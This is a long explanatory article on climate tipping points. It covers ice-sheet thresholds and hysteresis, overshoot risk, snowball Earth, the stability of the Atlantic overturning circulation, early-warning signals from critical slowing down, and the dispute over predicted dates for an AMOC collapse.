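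Earlier experiments started the cooling from an ice-free Antarctica, which people are unlikely to face. Swierczek-Jereczek and colleagues also reversed the warming at intermediate stages. When they simulated cooling from 2.3 °C of warming back to the pre-industrial temperature just after West Antarctica had collapsed, Antarctica lost enough ice to raise sea level by up to another metre. Snowfall decreased in the colder air, while the ocean was still too warm for the western ice to advance. Modest cooling could thus raise sea level further before any recovery began.

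### What the Antarctic models leave out

Neither model includes darkening. In other models that do, it drives the final collapse of the eastern interior, so the thresholds above about 6 °C could change considerably. Swierczek-Jereczek and colleagues also consider their 16-kilometre grid too coarse for reliable thresholds where the grounding line is unstable. They present their results as an explanation of the processes, and the count of 12 collapses may change in a finer model.

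Both models omit marine ice cliff instability, a proposed process in which an ice shelf breaks up and leaves cliffs so tall that they collapse under their own weight, exposing more tall cliffs behind them. Nobody has observed this in Antarctica, and a 2024 study using three ice-sheet models found West Antarctica less vulnerable to it than earlier work had suggested. If the process occurs, the ice could retreat sooner or faster.

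The models also set ocean warming near Antarctica to a fixed fraction of global warming, but the water beneath the ice shelves may have two states, one cold and one warm. Where wind keeps the sea in front of a shelf open, new sea ice forms and expels salt, and the cold, salty water sinks and fills the cavity below the shelf. If less sea ice forms, warmer deep water can enter and melt the shelf from below.

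*Bistability of ice-shelf cavity circulation and melt under coastal polynya forcing* (Saddier, Herbert and colleagues, October 2026) showed in a model that both states can exist at the same rate of salt release. A rotating current keeps fresh meltwater in front of the shelf, which makes it harder for surface water to sink and so preserves the warm state. The model's ice shelf is a simple wedge over a flat seabed. More realistic studies disagree about whether such a switch would reverse. Saddier and colleagues suggest that differences in simulated viscosity may be one reason, because the hysteresis in their model shrank when they made the water more viscous. If the switch is real, an ice shelf could keep melting quickly after the conditions that started the rapid melting had ended, which would add a second hysteresis loop to that of the ice.

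Scientists also disagree about whether part of West Antarctica has already passed its threshold. One modelling study found that the sector facing the Amundsen Sea may have, and another found that it had not. In the University of Exeter report, scientists conclude that 1 °C of warming may be too high to be a safe long-term limit for West Antarctica, and propose 0.5 °C as a precaution.

### Greenland

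Greenland's bed is mostly above sea level, so the melt-elevation feedback matters more there than the instability at the grounding line. Past warm periods suggest that modest warming is enough to remove much of the ice. Part of the ice sheet disappeared between 130,000 and 115,000 years ago, when the planet was up to about 1.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation. The ice sheet may have collapsed during another warm period about 400,000 years ago, when warming reached up to about 2 °C. The warm period 400,000 years ago probably removed more ice because it lasted longer. Earth's orbit was different from today's in both periods, so these temperatures can't be used directly as a modern threshold.

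Current estimates of the Greenland ice sheet's threshold differ partly because they measure different things. Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues (2023), in *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet*, used two ice-sheet models and found that abrupt loss begins between 1.7 and 2.3 °C of warming. Petrini and colleagues (2024) found that almost all the ice would melt at 3.2 to 3.4 °C, which is why the upper end of the assessed range rose from 3.0 to 3.4 °C. The 2.7 °C found by Sellevold and Vizcaíno is the warming at which surface melting accelerates, and is not a fold.

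Sinet and colleagues represent the whole Greenland ice sheet with a cubic equation, which has a fold at 1.52 °C and is fitted to the output of a detailed model. The equation is convenient for studying how Greenland affects the ocean, but it is a poor guide to regrowth because its jumps are the same size in both directions.

Ice sheets look much harder to regrow than to lose. Höning and colleagues (2024) simulated the Greenland ice sheet together with the rest of the climate. In their simulations, once southern Greenland had lost ice equivalent to more than 0.4 metres of sea level, complete regrowth required greenhouse gas concentrations below pre-industrial levels and took tens of thousands of years.

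An overshoot does not necessarily cause a collapse. In simulations by Bochow and colleagues, warming could peak at 6 °C or more without destroying most of the ice sheet, as long as it fell below 1.5 °C within a few centuries. This fits the overshoot rule, but the sea could still rise by up to several metres before the ice began to recover.

These simulations seem more hopeful than those of Höning and colleagues, in which a much smaller loss could not be fully reversed. But the two studies used different models and addressed different questions, since an ice sheet can avoid collapse without regaining its original size.

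How far the planet would have to cool also depends on timing. While most of the ice remains, warming has to fall below the collapse threshold, which Bochow and colleagues found to be 1.7 to 2.3 °C, so 1.5 °C would be low enough. Once the surface has sunk too far, the temperature has to fall below the recovery threshold, which may be colder than the pre-industrial climate.

### Overshoot across several elements

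Estimates of the risk of tipping across several elements combine uncertain thresholds, uncertain response times and possible future temperatures. In 2023 Nico Wunderling and colleagues simulated interactions among the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Atlantic circulation and the Amazon rainforest. They found that temporarily overshooting a final temperature could raise the risk of tipping by up to 72% compared with reaching the same temperature without an overshoot.

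Möller, Högner and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks*, applied a model of the same four elements to emission scenarios. If countries follow current policies for the rest of the century, the chance that at least one element tips by 2300 is 45% (range 23 to 71%), even if warming later returns below 1.5 °C. The risk grows with every tenth of a degree of overshoot, and grows faster once peak warming exceeds 2 °C.

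For the 2025 assessment, researchers drew thresholds and response times at random from the published ranges, applied the overshoot rule and counted how many elements tipped. This calculation covers more elements, including coral reefs.

| Peak warming | If warming stays at the peak | If warming exceeds 1.5 °C for only 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | three tip, about as likely as not | no overshoot |
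| 2 °C | five tip, about as likely as not | three tip, about as likely as not |
| 3 °C | eight tip, likely | four tip, likely |

At a peak of 3 °C, a shorter overshoot roughly halves the number of elements that tip. But returning from 3 °C within a century would require removing carbon dioxide at rates the researchers consider unlikely to be feasible. Most of the thresholds come from studies of single elements, and links between elements could lower them.

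The Ecologist's *Climate nears tipping points* reports that a later study co-led by Wunderling found that even a small and fairly brief overshoot of 1.5 °C could trigger up to five tipping points. In the article, Wunderling argued against planning around a best guess and compared the risk with that of a house fire. The 2025 assessment applies similar reasoning to the ice sheets. The best estimates of their thresholds allow a short overshoot, but there is a real chance that the true thresholds are below 1.5 °C, so the researchers recommend that warming eventually return below 1 °C.

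### Permanent loss and slow loss

An ice sheet, unlike an extinct species, can form again after it disappears. Antarctica was largely free of ice until about 34 million years ago, when the planet cooled and an ice sheet grew. Ice loss can therefore be reversed in principle, but the cooling required may not be achievable.

An ice sheet would regrow slowly even in a cold enough climate. Antarctica receives snow equal to roughly 17 centimetres of ice a year. If none of it melted or flowed away, building an ice sheet two kilometres thick would still take about 12,000 years. A model run that cooled the planet and stopped after 1,000 years would show little recovery, whether or not the temperature had fallen below the recovery threshold.

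The Greenland ice sheet would take between 1,000 and 10,000 years to collapse, and stronger warming would shorten that. West Antarctica could collapse faster. In models, Antarctica loses enough ice under high emissions to raise sea level by up to 4.4 metres by 2300. Slow loss gives coastal cities time to adapt and leaves some chance of reversing the warming before the ice passes the point of collapse. It also means that people alive today could commit their descendants to a rise in sea level that they won't live to see.

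### A frozen Earth

Some models have two stable states for the whole planet. In *A stable hothouse triggered by a tipping mechanism*, Chavez, Rombouts and Ghil (2026) describe a four-equation model in which high emissions push the Earth into a climate about 10 °C warmer than today's. In the model, algae darken the ice on land, and plants absorb less carbon as heat damages them. The model reproduces past temperatures well, but it averages over the whole planet, and they caution that confidence in the result should reflect the model's simplicity.

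The evidence for a colder second state is much stronger. Sunlight supplies an average of about 340 watts per square metre. Today's Earth reflects 30% of it and absorbs 238 watts, while an Earth covered in ice and snow might reflect 60% and absorb 136. In a common approximation, the Earth gives off 203 + 2.1T watts per square metre at an average temperature of T °C. The energy absorbed and given off then balance at about 17 °C for today's surface and at −32 °C for the frozen one, with the same sunlight and carbon dioxide concentration.

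Models of this kind predicted such a "deep freeze" before geologists had good evidence that one had happened. Chemical traces in rocks more than 600 million years old later supported the prediction, and scientists now call the state "snowball Earth".

A frozen planet needs a great deal of carbon dioxide to thaw. If ice in the tropics starts to melt when the average temperature reaches −18 °C, warming the planet to that point from −32 °C takes about 29 extra watts per square metre. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds only about 3.7 watts per square metre, so the planet needs about eight doublings, or some 250 times the pre-industrial amount. More careful estimates are higher. In 1992 Ken Caldeira and James Kasting calculated about 400 times the pre-industrial level, and in Raymond Pierrehumbert's 2004 simulations the planet was still far from thawing at an even higher concentration. Dust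 and volcanic ash would darken the ice, so less carbon dioxide would be needed.

Volcanoes probably supplied the carbon dioxide. Rain and rock normally remove it from the air by reacting with it, but these reactions almost stop when ice covers the land, so the gas accumulates over millions of years. Once the ice began to melt, the darker surface absorbed more sunlight. Because the carbon dioxide was still in the air, the planet warmed far beyond its temperature before the freeze.

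## The Atlantic overturning circulation

Warm, salty water flows north near the surface of the Atlantic, loses heat to the air, sinks at high latitudes and returns south at depth. Oceanographers call this the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC. It helps keep western Europe mild.

Cold and salt both make water denser, and dense water sinks. Rain, rivers and melting ice add fresh water to the northern Atlantic, while the circulation brings salt from the subtropics, where evaporation makes the water saltier. If the flow weakens, it brings less salt, so the northern water becomes lighter and the flow weakens further. This positive salt feedback is the main reason to suspect that the circulation has two stable states.

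A weaker flow also brings less heat, so the northern water cools and becomes denser, which is a negative feedback. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026, *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*) found in a detailed climate model that this effect is smaller than the effect of the salt.

### Stommel's two boxes

In 1961 the oceanographer Henry Stommel reduced the problem to two boxes of well-mixed water, one at low latitudes and one at high latitudes, with a flow between them. Herho, Anwar and colleagues (2026) set out the derivation in *Conservation Constraints and Distributed Advective Memory in a Reduced Model*.

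The air keeps the temperature difference between the boxes almost constant, because surface water exchanges heat with it quickly, but the salinity difference S can change. The low-latitude box is warmer, which makes its water lighter, and saltier, which makes it heavier. In units where these two effects cancel at S = 1, the density difference that drives the flow is proportional to 1 − S. The flow is then 1 − S in scaled units, and it is positive when water sinks in the north.

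Evaporation at low latitudes and rain at high latitudes increase S at a constant rate F, the freshwater input. The flow swaps water between the boxes and so reduces S, at a rate equal to the size of the flow times S. The direction of the flow makes no difference to this mixing, so the equation uses the absolute value:

dS/dt = F − |1 − S|S

When S is below 1, the equilibria satisfy F = S(1 − S). The right-hand side has a maximum of 0.25, at S = 0.5, so no equilibrium with sinking in the north exists if F is larger than that. If F is between 0 and 0.25, there are two. The one with the smaller S is stable, because a slightly larger salinity difference makes the flow remove salt faster. The other is unstable, because a slightly larger difference slows the flow so much that it removes salt more slowly, and the difference keeps growing. A third equilibrium has S above 1 and a weak reversed flow,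 with water sinking at low latitudes. It is stable for any positive F.

| Freshwater input F | Flow while F is rising | Unstable equilibrium | Flow while F is falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.14 |
| 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 0.30 | −0.24 | none | −0.24 |

As F rises slowly from 0 to 0.25, the flow falls from 1 to 0.5. Above 0.25, the strong state no longer exists, and the flow reverses to about −0.21. If F then falls, the reversed flow weakens but does not switch back at 0.25. It stops only when F reaches zero, and any reduction in S then restarts the old circulation. Since some rain always falls on the northern Atlantic, a collapse in this model is permanent unless something removes fresh water from the north.

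For S below 1, the Stommel model can be written as dS/dt = (F − 0.25) + (S − 0.5)², which is the fold equation used earlier for overshoots. The inverse-square rule therefore applies near the collapse threshold. If F peaks at 0.26, the flow does not collapse as long as F stays above 0.25 for less than 20 time units.

The recovery threshold is exactly zero only because Stommel's equation leaves out mixing that continues when the flow stops. Herho and colleagues include it, along with a smoother formula for the flow:

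dx/dt = p − x(1 + m(1 − x)²)

Here x is the salinity difference, p is the freshwater input and m is the strength of the flow relative to the mixing. Two stable states exist only if m is more than 3. At m = 4 the circulation collapses when p rises to 1 and recovers when p falls to 0.93, so the loop is narrow. At m = 12 the loop is wider, with collapse at 2.13 and recovery at 0.98. Whether the real ocean has hysteresis therefore depends on how much water it would exchange without the overturning, which a box model cannot determine.

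Herho and colleagues also asked whether the route by which water returns to the Atlantic matters, since some of it arrives as salty water from the Indian Ocean. They added boxes for the Indian, Pacific and deep oceans and showed that, in a steady state, the salt these oceans supply depends only on how much fresh water the Atlantic loses through the air, so the route does not change the strength of the salt feedback. The salt's travel time does matter, because a delayed feedback can make the strong circulation start to oscillate before it reaches the fold. The equilibrium curve alone can therefore overstate how stable the circulation is.

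### A loop in a full climate model

Climate modellers look for the same loop by adding fresh water to the surface of the simulated North Atlantic, which they call hosing. They measure the flow of added water in sverdrups (Sv), or millions of cubic metres a second. Simpler models had shown hysteresis for decades, but detailed ones take so much computing time that modellers usually added a large amount of water quickly. Adding it that way makes it impossible to tell a fold from a delayed response.

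In *Asymmetry of AMOC Hysteresis in a State-of-the-Art Global Climate Model*, Van Westen and Dijkstra (2023) simulated adding water to the ocean between 20°N and 50°N. They increased the amount by 0.0003 Sv a year for 2,200 years, until it reached 0.66 Sv, and then reduced it at the same rate. They removed an equal amount over the rest of the ocean to keep the total salt concentration unchanged.

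| Model year | Added fresh water (Sv) | Strength of the circulation (Sv) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 |
| 1,750 | 0.53 | 10 |
| 1,850 | 0.56 | 2 |
| 2,200 | 0.66 | near 0 |
| 3,500 | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| 4,090 | 0.09 | 5 |
| 4,170 | 0.07 | 33 |

The simulated circulation weakened gradually for 1,750 years, much as Stommel's model predicts, and then lost most of its remaining strength within a century. It recovered only when the added water had fallen to about 0.1 Sv, less than a fifth of the amount at which it collapsed. The added water changed by less than 0.03 Sv during each of these jumps, so feedbacks within the model drove both the collapse and the recovery.

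Even at this slow pace, part of the loop could be due to lag. In a better test, Van Westen and colleagues held the added water constant for 500 years at 0.18 Sv and at 0.45 Sv. The strong and the collapsed circulation were both steady at each value, so the loop contains two stable states, at least over centuries.

Other runs show that the circulation can collapse before the fold. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions*, analysed five runs that started from different points on the way to collapse, each with the added water held constant. The circulation survived at 0.45 and 0.47 Sv but collapsed within about two centuries at 0.48, 0.50 and 0.51 Sv. Herrera-Marín attributes the collapses to random variations in the simulated climate. The 0.51 Sv run is a less clear case because van Westen and colleagues put the fold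 at about 0.5 Sv, so the strong state may no longer have existed there.

### Sea ice and the fast recovery

The salt feedback does not explain why the circulation took so long to recover. Its direction depends on whether the circulation brings a net amount of salt or fresh water into the Atlantic across its southern edge. A weaker flow makes the Atlantic fresher if the circulation brings in salt, but saltier if it brings in fresh water, which helps the circulation recover. In simpler models, the strong circulation switches between these two cases at the recovery threshold. In van Westen and Dijkstra's run, it switched at about 0.3 Sv.

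A weak northward flow restarted at roughly this value, around model year 3,500, but it stayed below 5 Sv and south of 40°N. Full recovery came about 700 years later than expected from the salt balance.

Van Westen and Dijkstra attribute the delayed recovery to sea ice. After the collapse, less heat reached the north, and winter ice spread as far south as 45°N. The ice insulated the ocean from the cold air above, so the water could not cool enough to sink. This kept the circulation weak even after the salt balance had begun to favour recovery.

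The sea ice gave way over a few winters. The weak circulation had been carrying slightly more heat north each century, and in the winter of model years 4,090 to 4,091 part of the Irminger basin, south-west of Iceland, did not freeze over. The opening grew to about 646,000 square kilometres. Cold air chilled the exposed water, which mixed down to 1,600 metres and brought up warmer water that kept the opening from freezing. The same thing happened the next winter. The stronger sinking drew more warm water north, which melted more ice and exposed more water to the air.

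Because the ice had delayed the recovery for so long, the ocean was far from its usual balance when the ice opened. The circulation shot up to 33 Sv, nearly twice its original strength, before declining. It strengthened by 0.76 Sv a year in the fastest 20 years of the recovery and weakened by 0.12 Sv a year in the fastest 20 years of the collapse, so by this measure the recovery was about six times faster. Measured over 100 years, it was only 3.6 times faster.

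Ice cores from Greenland show a similar asymmetry. During the last ice age, Greenland repeatedly warmed abruptly, in some cases by more than 10 °C, and then cooled more slowly. Van Westen and Dijkstra think that a circulation that recovers faster than it collapses could explain this pattern. But how long sea ice delays a recovery probably differs between models, because they simulate different amounts of ice.

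A collapse is still hard to undo despite the fast jump. In this model, the circulation barely recovered for nearly 1,900 years while the added water fell by over four-fifths.

### Does today's ocean have two states?

A temporary disturbance could shut the circulation down for good only if today's climate lies in the range with two states. Herho and colleagues cite a 2005 comparison that put 11 simplified climate models through the same freshwater test. Today's climate fell in the range with two states in seven of them. The hysteresis loops were between 0.2 and 0.5 Sv wide.

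The detailed model does not settle the question directly either. Without added fresh water, its only stable state is the strong circulation. Van Westen and Dijkstra attribute this to errors in the model's simulated rainfall and evaporation, which shift both thresholds to higher freshwater inputs. The model's collapse threshold, about 0.5 Sv, is around 65 times Greenland's current rate of meltwater loss. Van Westen and colleagues therefore treat part of the added water as a correction for the model's errors, and think the real circulation is probably closer to its threshold than the model's is.

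Many oceanographers now doubt that freshwater experiments are the right guide. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 61 specialists held in June 2026. The participants broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken as the planet warms, but disagreed about whether it could tip under realistic conditions and whether it has already weakened since 1850. They also found the evidence for a total collapse in the past less convincing than they once had, although the circulation's strength almost certainly changed.

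MacGilchrist and colleagues recommend that modellers study tipping by raising carbon dioxide rather than by adding fresh water. Freshwater experiments use more water than melting ice could plausibly supply, and warm air may instead weaken the circulation by preventing the ocean from losing heat. Finding hysteresis in response to fresh water therefore does not show that the circulation has hysteresis in response to temperature.

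### Shutdown or a weak flow?

Two studies published in 2025 seemed to reach opposite conclusions about how warming affects the circulation. *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker, Bell and colleagues, 2025) concluded that a collapse this century is unlikely. The Independent reports that the study examined 34 models with either four times as much carbon dioxide or a large input of fresh water. The circulation weakened by 20 to 81% over 90 years but did not stop completely in any model.

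Their explanation is that winds around Antarctica pull deep water up to the surface, and an equal amount of water has to sink somewhere else. As long as the winds blow, some of it sinks in the Atlantic, unless a new overturning circulation in the Pacific takes over. Nearly all the models developed a Pacific circulation, but it was too weak to balance the water rising around Antarctica. Baker told Scientific American that a collapse of the Atlantic circulation is unlikely but not impossible.

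*Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse* (Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues, 2025) uses model runs that continue to 2300 or later. According to their *Corrigendum* (2025), the northern part of the circulation shuts down by 2300 in 70% of runs with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions. These percentages are not probabilities, because only some modelling centres extended their runs and different models share assumptions.

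In these runs, deep winter mixing stops around the middle of this century in the seas where dense water forms, and the circulation shuts down later. *The Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) ceases in many CMIP6 projections after 2100* (Rahmstorf, Drijfhout and colleagues, 2025) describes what remains as a shallow, wind-driven flow in the top 200 metres. Below that, less than 2 Sv moves north, or none at all. In a statement from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, Stefan Rahmstorf said that the currents take 50 to 100 years to wind down after the tipping point, and that the models omit extra meltwater from Greenland.

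The two results conflict less than their titles do. A 90-year run could end before a shutdown that takes up to a century is complete. Part of the conflict is also a difference in wording. If a circulation of 17 Sv weakens by 81%, about 3 Sv remains, which Baker and colleagues count as a continuing flow and others might call a collapse. The results still differ on how strongly the winds near Antarctica would sustain sinking in the north over several centuries.

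Neither set of experiments shows hysteresis, because neither returned the climate to its earlier state. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026), in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, acknowledge that nobody can yet tell whether the weak circulation in the extended runs is a stable state or a very long transient. They consider the distinction somewhat academic because the weak circulation can last for many centuries. That is fair for people living through it, but the distinction matters for judging whether later cooling would restore the circulation.

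### Are the models too unstable?

Climate scientists long suspected that their models made the circulation too stable. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks, one of whom led the shutdown study, ask whether the newest models make it too unstable. They are concerned because measurements of the circulation show no clear decline, and because some of the models overestimate the warming from carbon dioxide and the effects of falling air pollution.

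Breaking the shutdown into steps helps find where the models could go wrong. Northern waters lose less heat in winter when the air is warmer, so a smaller volume of dense water forms. The reduced heat loss has at least ten times the effect of fresh water, even with Greenland's meltwater included. The dense water normally collects along the western edge of the Atlantic at a depth of one to two kilometres, and the resulting pressure difference between west and east drives the deep flow south. Once the supply of dense water stops, the pressure difference takes about 50 years to disappear.

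Several feedbacks then add to the change. The weaker circulation brings less salt north. Weaker mixing also brings up less of the salty water below the surface, which freshens the surface further. The atmosphere carries more heat north, partly replacing the heat the ocean no longer delivers, so the northern waters still cannot cool. Sea ice eventually grows and leaves salt in the water, which counteracts the freshening, but in the models this effect is too late and too weak to prevent the collapse.

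Each step could be wrong in models that divide the ocean into cells about 100 kilometres wide. Swirling currents smaller than this might trap heat in narrow bands instead of spreading it over the places where water sinks. Almost every model also lacks the densest water that spills over the sea floor between Greenland and Iceland, so its layers may separate too easily. The salt feedback, however, does not appear too strong on average across the models. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks recommend testing each step against finer models and observations, and they do not conclude that the models are probably too unstable.

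The observations are weak evidence in either direction. Instruments have measured the whole circulation at 26°N only since 2004, and they show a slight decline of marginal significance. Detecting a lasting trend would probably take 30 to 70 years of data. The current past Florida, which is one part of the flow, has been broadly steady for about four decades. But the deep southward current at 26°N has weakened over the past two decades, and deep mixing in the Labrador Sea shut down at times between 2021 and 2023. If the models are too sensitive to carbon dioxide, they would mainly be wrong about when a shutdown starts, and the circulation could still have a threshold.

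### Slow and fast warming

The danger is usually described as a warming threshold, which assessments put between 1.4 and 8 °C. Van Westen and colleagues argue that there may be no single threshold temperature, because the circulation can fail to keep up with rapid change, which is called rate-induced tipping. They used the model from the 4,400-year run, kept 0.45 Sv of fresh water in place as a correction, and raised carbon dioxide to about four times its pre-industrial level at three different rates.

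| Rise in carbon dioxide (parts per million a year) | Length of the run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,750 years | strong at 5.5 °C of warming |
| 2.5 | 350 years | collapse begins at 2.02 °C |
| 5.0 | 175 years | collapse begins at 1.99 °C |

Carbon dioxide is now rising by about 2.6 parts per million a year. In the slow run, the surface and the deep ocean had time to warm together, so surface water could still become dense enough to sink. More evaporation left the warmer Atlantic saltier. Sea ice also retreated, and after about 800 years water began to sink in the Labrador Sea, which strengthened the circulation by about 3 Sv. In the faster runs, the surface became lighter much sooner than the water below it. Sinking stopped, fresh water built up in the north, and the salt feedback became dominant. Dijkstra says the ocean "simply can't keep up" with faster warming in SciTechDaily's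 *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor That Could Trigger an Atlantic Ocean* (2026).

A five-box model shows how this can happen. Warming the air over the northern Atlantic by 5 °C lowers the freshwater threshold from 0.486 to 0.342 Sv. If the freshwater input stays at 0.45 Sv, the strong circulation disappears at any speed of warming. If instead each degree of warming in the northern ocean reduces the input by 0.04 Sv through evaporation, the ocean's eventual warming of 3.17 °C brings the input down to 0.32 Sv, below the new threshold. With warming of 0.01 °C a year, the input falls in time and the circulation survives. At 0.05 °C a year, the threshold falls below the input before the ocean has warmed enough, and the circulation collapses, although a strong state exists at the final temperature.

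The fast path in this small model crosses a fold, so it resembles an overshoot that lasts too long as much as rate-induced tipping. Nobody knows which description fits the full model, and van Westen and colleagues avoid calling its collapse a tipping point.

The results also depend on how much water the correction adds. In an intermediate emissions scenario, the circulation collapsed with 0.45 Sv of added water but recovered with 0.18 Sv. With the larger amount, it was already weakened at the start, at only 13 Sv. The slow run is therefore good evidence that speed can matter, but the 2 °C figure is much less certain. Slower emissions would help in any case. In the low-emissions run, the circulation weakened and then recovered, even with the larger amount.

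### Greenland and the Amazon

Greenland's effect on the circulation depends on how fast the ice sheet melts, not on how much ice has gone. If the whole sheet melted in 1,000 years, the fast end of the estimates, it would release about 0.08 Sv on average. That is roughly ten times the present rate but only a sixth of the rate that collapsed the circulation in the detailed model. Over 10,000 years, it would release 0.008 Sv. Greenland's meltwater could therefore tip the circulation only if the real threshold is much lower than the model's, or if warming has already weakened the flow.

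In the paired models of Sinet and colleagues, the circulation could survive if the ice sheet collapsed slowly enough. The ocean can also tip first. Ritchie and colleagues show that a gradual change in one system can tip a second before the first reaches its own threshold, if the second starts close to its threshold or the connection between them is strong. So a collapse of the Atlantic circulation would not prove that Greenland had already passed its tipping point.

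A weaker circulation cools the northern Atlantic, which moves the tropical rain belt south and changes rainfall over the Amazon. Sinet and colleagues assume that the Amazon dries in proportion to the loss of flow. If it became wetter instead, the weakening would not push the forest towards this threshold. The circulation briefly falls below its final collapsed strength, so under their assumption the driest period is temporary. Because the modelled forest responds within years, the trees could be gone before the circulation had finished collapsing.

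These links could also delay a recovery. If Greenland had passed its threshold, its ice would keep melting into the Atlantic after people had brought the temperature down. A collapsed circulation would carry less heat towards Greenland and might slow the melting, but the freshwater input could still stay above its old value for centuries. Cooling the planet to its earlier temperature would then not return the ocean to its earlier conditions, even if the circulation had no hysteresis loop of its own.

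## Whether a threshold can be seen in advance

If people knew that a system was near its collapse threshold, they could stop in time, and the difficulty of recovery would matter much less. A system's state is often a poor guide because it may change little before a collapse, as in the model lake. Researchers therefore also study how a system fluctuates, since a system near a fold recovers more slowly from small disturbances.

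### Why recovery slows near a fold

Near a fold, a system behaves like dy/dt = m + y². Let d be the distance left to the fold, so that m = −d and the stable state is at y = −√d. If a disturbance moves y away from this state by a small amount u, then u changes at the rate

(−√d + u)² − d = −2√d × u + u²

When u is small, u² is negligible, so the disturbance dies away at the rate 2√d. This rate falls as the system approaches the fold, an effect called critical slowing down. The rate halves when the distance d to the fold falls to a quarter of its value, and it is zero at the fold.

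Slower recovery also makes random fluctuations larger. Let α be the recovery rate and V the variance, which measures how widely the state scatters around its average. Random disturbances of strength s add s² to the variance per unit of time, while recovery removes 2αV. The two balance at V = s²/(2α), so halving the recovery rate doubles the variance.

The correlation between successive measurements, called the autocorrelation, rises too. If someone measures the system at intervals of Δt, a fraction e^(−αΔt) of any deviation remains at the next measurement. This fraction is the autocorrelation, and it approaches 1 as α approaches zero.

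The table shows these quantities for the lower state of the cubic model, dx/dt = 3x − x³ + m, with weak noise and a measurement every 0.25 time units. The fold is at m = 2.

| m | State x | Recovery rate | Variance compared with m = 0 | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.73 | 6.00 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 4.04 | 1.5 | 0.36 |
| 1.6 | −1.35 | 2.43 | 2.5 | 0.54 |
| 1.9 | −1.18 | 1.16 | 5.2 | 0.75 |
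| 1.975 | −1.09 | 0.56 | 10.6 | 0.87 |

In each of the last two steps, the distance to the fold shrinks to a quarter and the recovery rate roughly halves.

Near the fold, the square of the recovery rate is proportional to d, so one can estimate where the fold is by plotting that square against m and extending the line to zero. Using the rows for m = 1.6 and 1.9 gives 1.99, which is almost right. Using the rows for 0 and 1 gives 1.83, which is too low because the square-root rule holds only close to the fold.

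### Tests in whole lakes

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested these signals by slowly changing a lake's food web. Small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake, which held only 39 adult largemouth bass, a predator. The researchers added 12 bass in 2008 and 30 in 2009. The bass produced about 1,300 young in 2009, and the small fish declined. By August 2010 the lake resembled a nearby one that bass already dominated, which the researchers had left alone for comparison.

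They measured chlorophyll in both lakes and calculated its variance and recovery rate over a rolling 28-day window. During much of 2009 and early 2010, the variance was far higher in the altered lake than in the other, and at times the recovery rate was close to zero. These signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

The researchers describe their conditions as ideal because they changed the lake slowly, sampled it often and had a second lake with the same weather for comparison. But the signals appeared after the food web had begun to change, and nobody knows whether the lake passed a fold. The experiment also did not test whether acting on a warning could have stopped the change.

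*Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings* (2017) describes an experiment, led by Michael Pace, that used early warnings to reverse an algal bloom in a lake. The researchers gradually added nutrients to one lake, added them continuously to a second and left a third alone. They stopped adding nutrients to the first lake when its warning indicators passed limits set beforehand. According to the University of Virginia, the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom. The algae soon declined to levels like those in the untouched lake, while a large bloom formed in the lake that still received nutrients.

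This shows that a warning can come early enough to act on when algae respond within days and managers can stop the nutrients at once. The warning may not have prevented a hard-to-reverse change, though, because a lake with only one stable state would also have cleared once the nutrients stopped.

Buelo, Pace and Carpenter combined another bloom experiment with earlier ones, including lakes that received no nutrients. Indicators calculated over time raised alarms more often before a bloom than when no bloom was near. Indicators based on differences between places in a lake were unreliable, because their values in the enriched and comparison lakes overlapped.

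### A date for the Atlantic collapse

No one can run such a test on the Atlantic circulation, and direct measurements of it cover only a short period, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used sea-surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020. They chose the temperature of the northern Atlantic because a weaker circulation brings less heat there, and subtracted twice the global average change to remove the effect of global warming.

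Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen calculated the variance and autocorrelation over moving 50-year windows. Both rose above their normal range in windows centred on about 1970 and stayed there. They then fitted a fold equation with noise to the record, assuming that the control variable moves towards the fold at a constant speed. This put the fold at 2057, with a published 95% interval of 2025 to 2095. They later found an error, which they explained in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (2024), a note to their updated code. The corrected estimate is 2065, with an interval of 2037 to 2109.

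Other methods give similar dates. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) uses salinity near the southern edge of the Atlantic and puts the collapse between 2037 and 2064, with a mean of 2050. *Machine-learning prediction of tipping with applications to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (Panahi, Kong and colleagues, 2024) gives a window of 2040 to 2065. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, partly because the salinity estimate uses the region that best predicted a collapse in one climate model, and that model may not represent the real ocean well.

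Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*, argue that the records cannot support any date. Their main objection is that the fitted equation contains a fold whatever values its parameters take, so fitting it always produces a date. They replaced it with a cubic equation, which can represent either a fold or a smooth decline. The cubic fitted the temperatures at least as well, and its best fit was a continuing decline with no collapse.

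They then used this best fit to generate 1,000 artificial records of a circulation that never tips. The original method still gave collapse dates clustered around the middle of this century. About three-quarters of the artificial records also passed the original test for rising variance and autocorrelation.

The stated interval is too narrow even if the fold equation is right. In one set of artificial records with a true date of 2174, the method gave an interval at least as early as the published one about 15% of the time. The interval is too narrow partly because the fitting procedure includes an extra term that discourages certain parameter values. Without that term, an improved version of the method gives an interval of 2042 to 5108.

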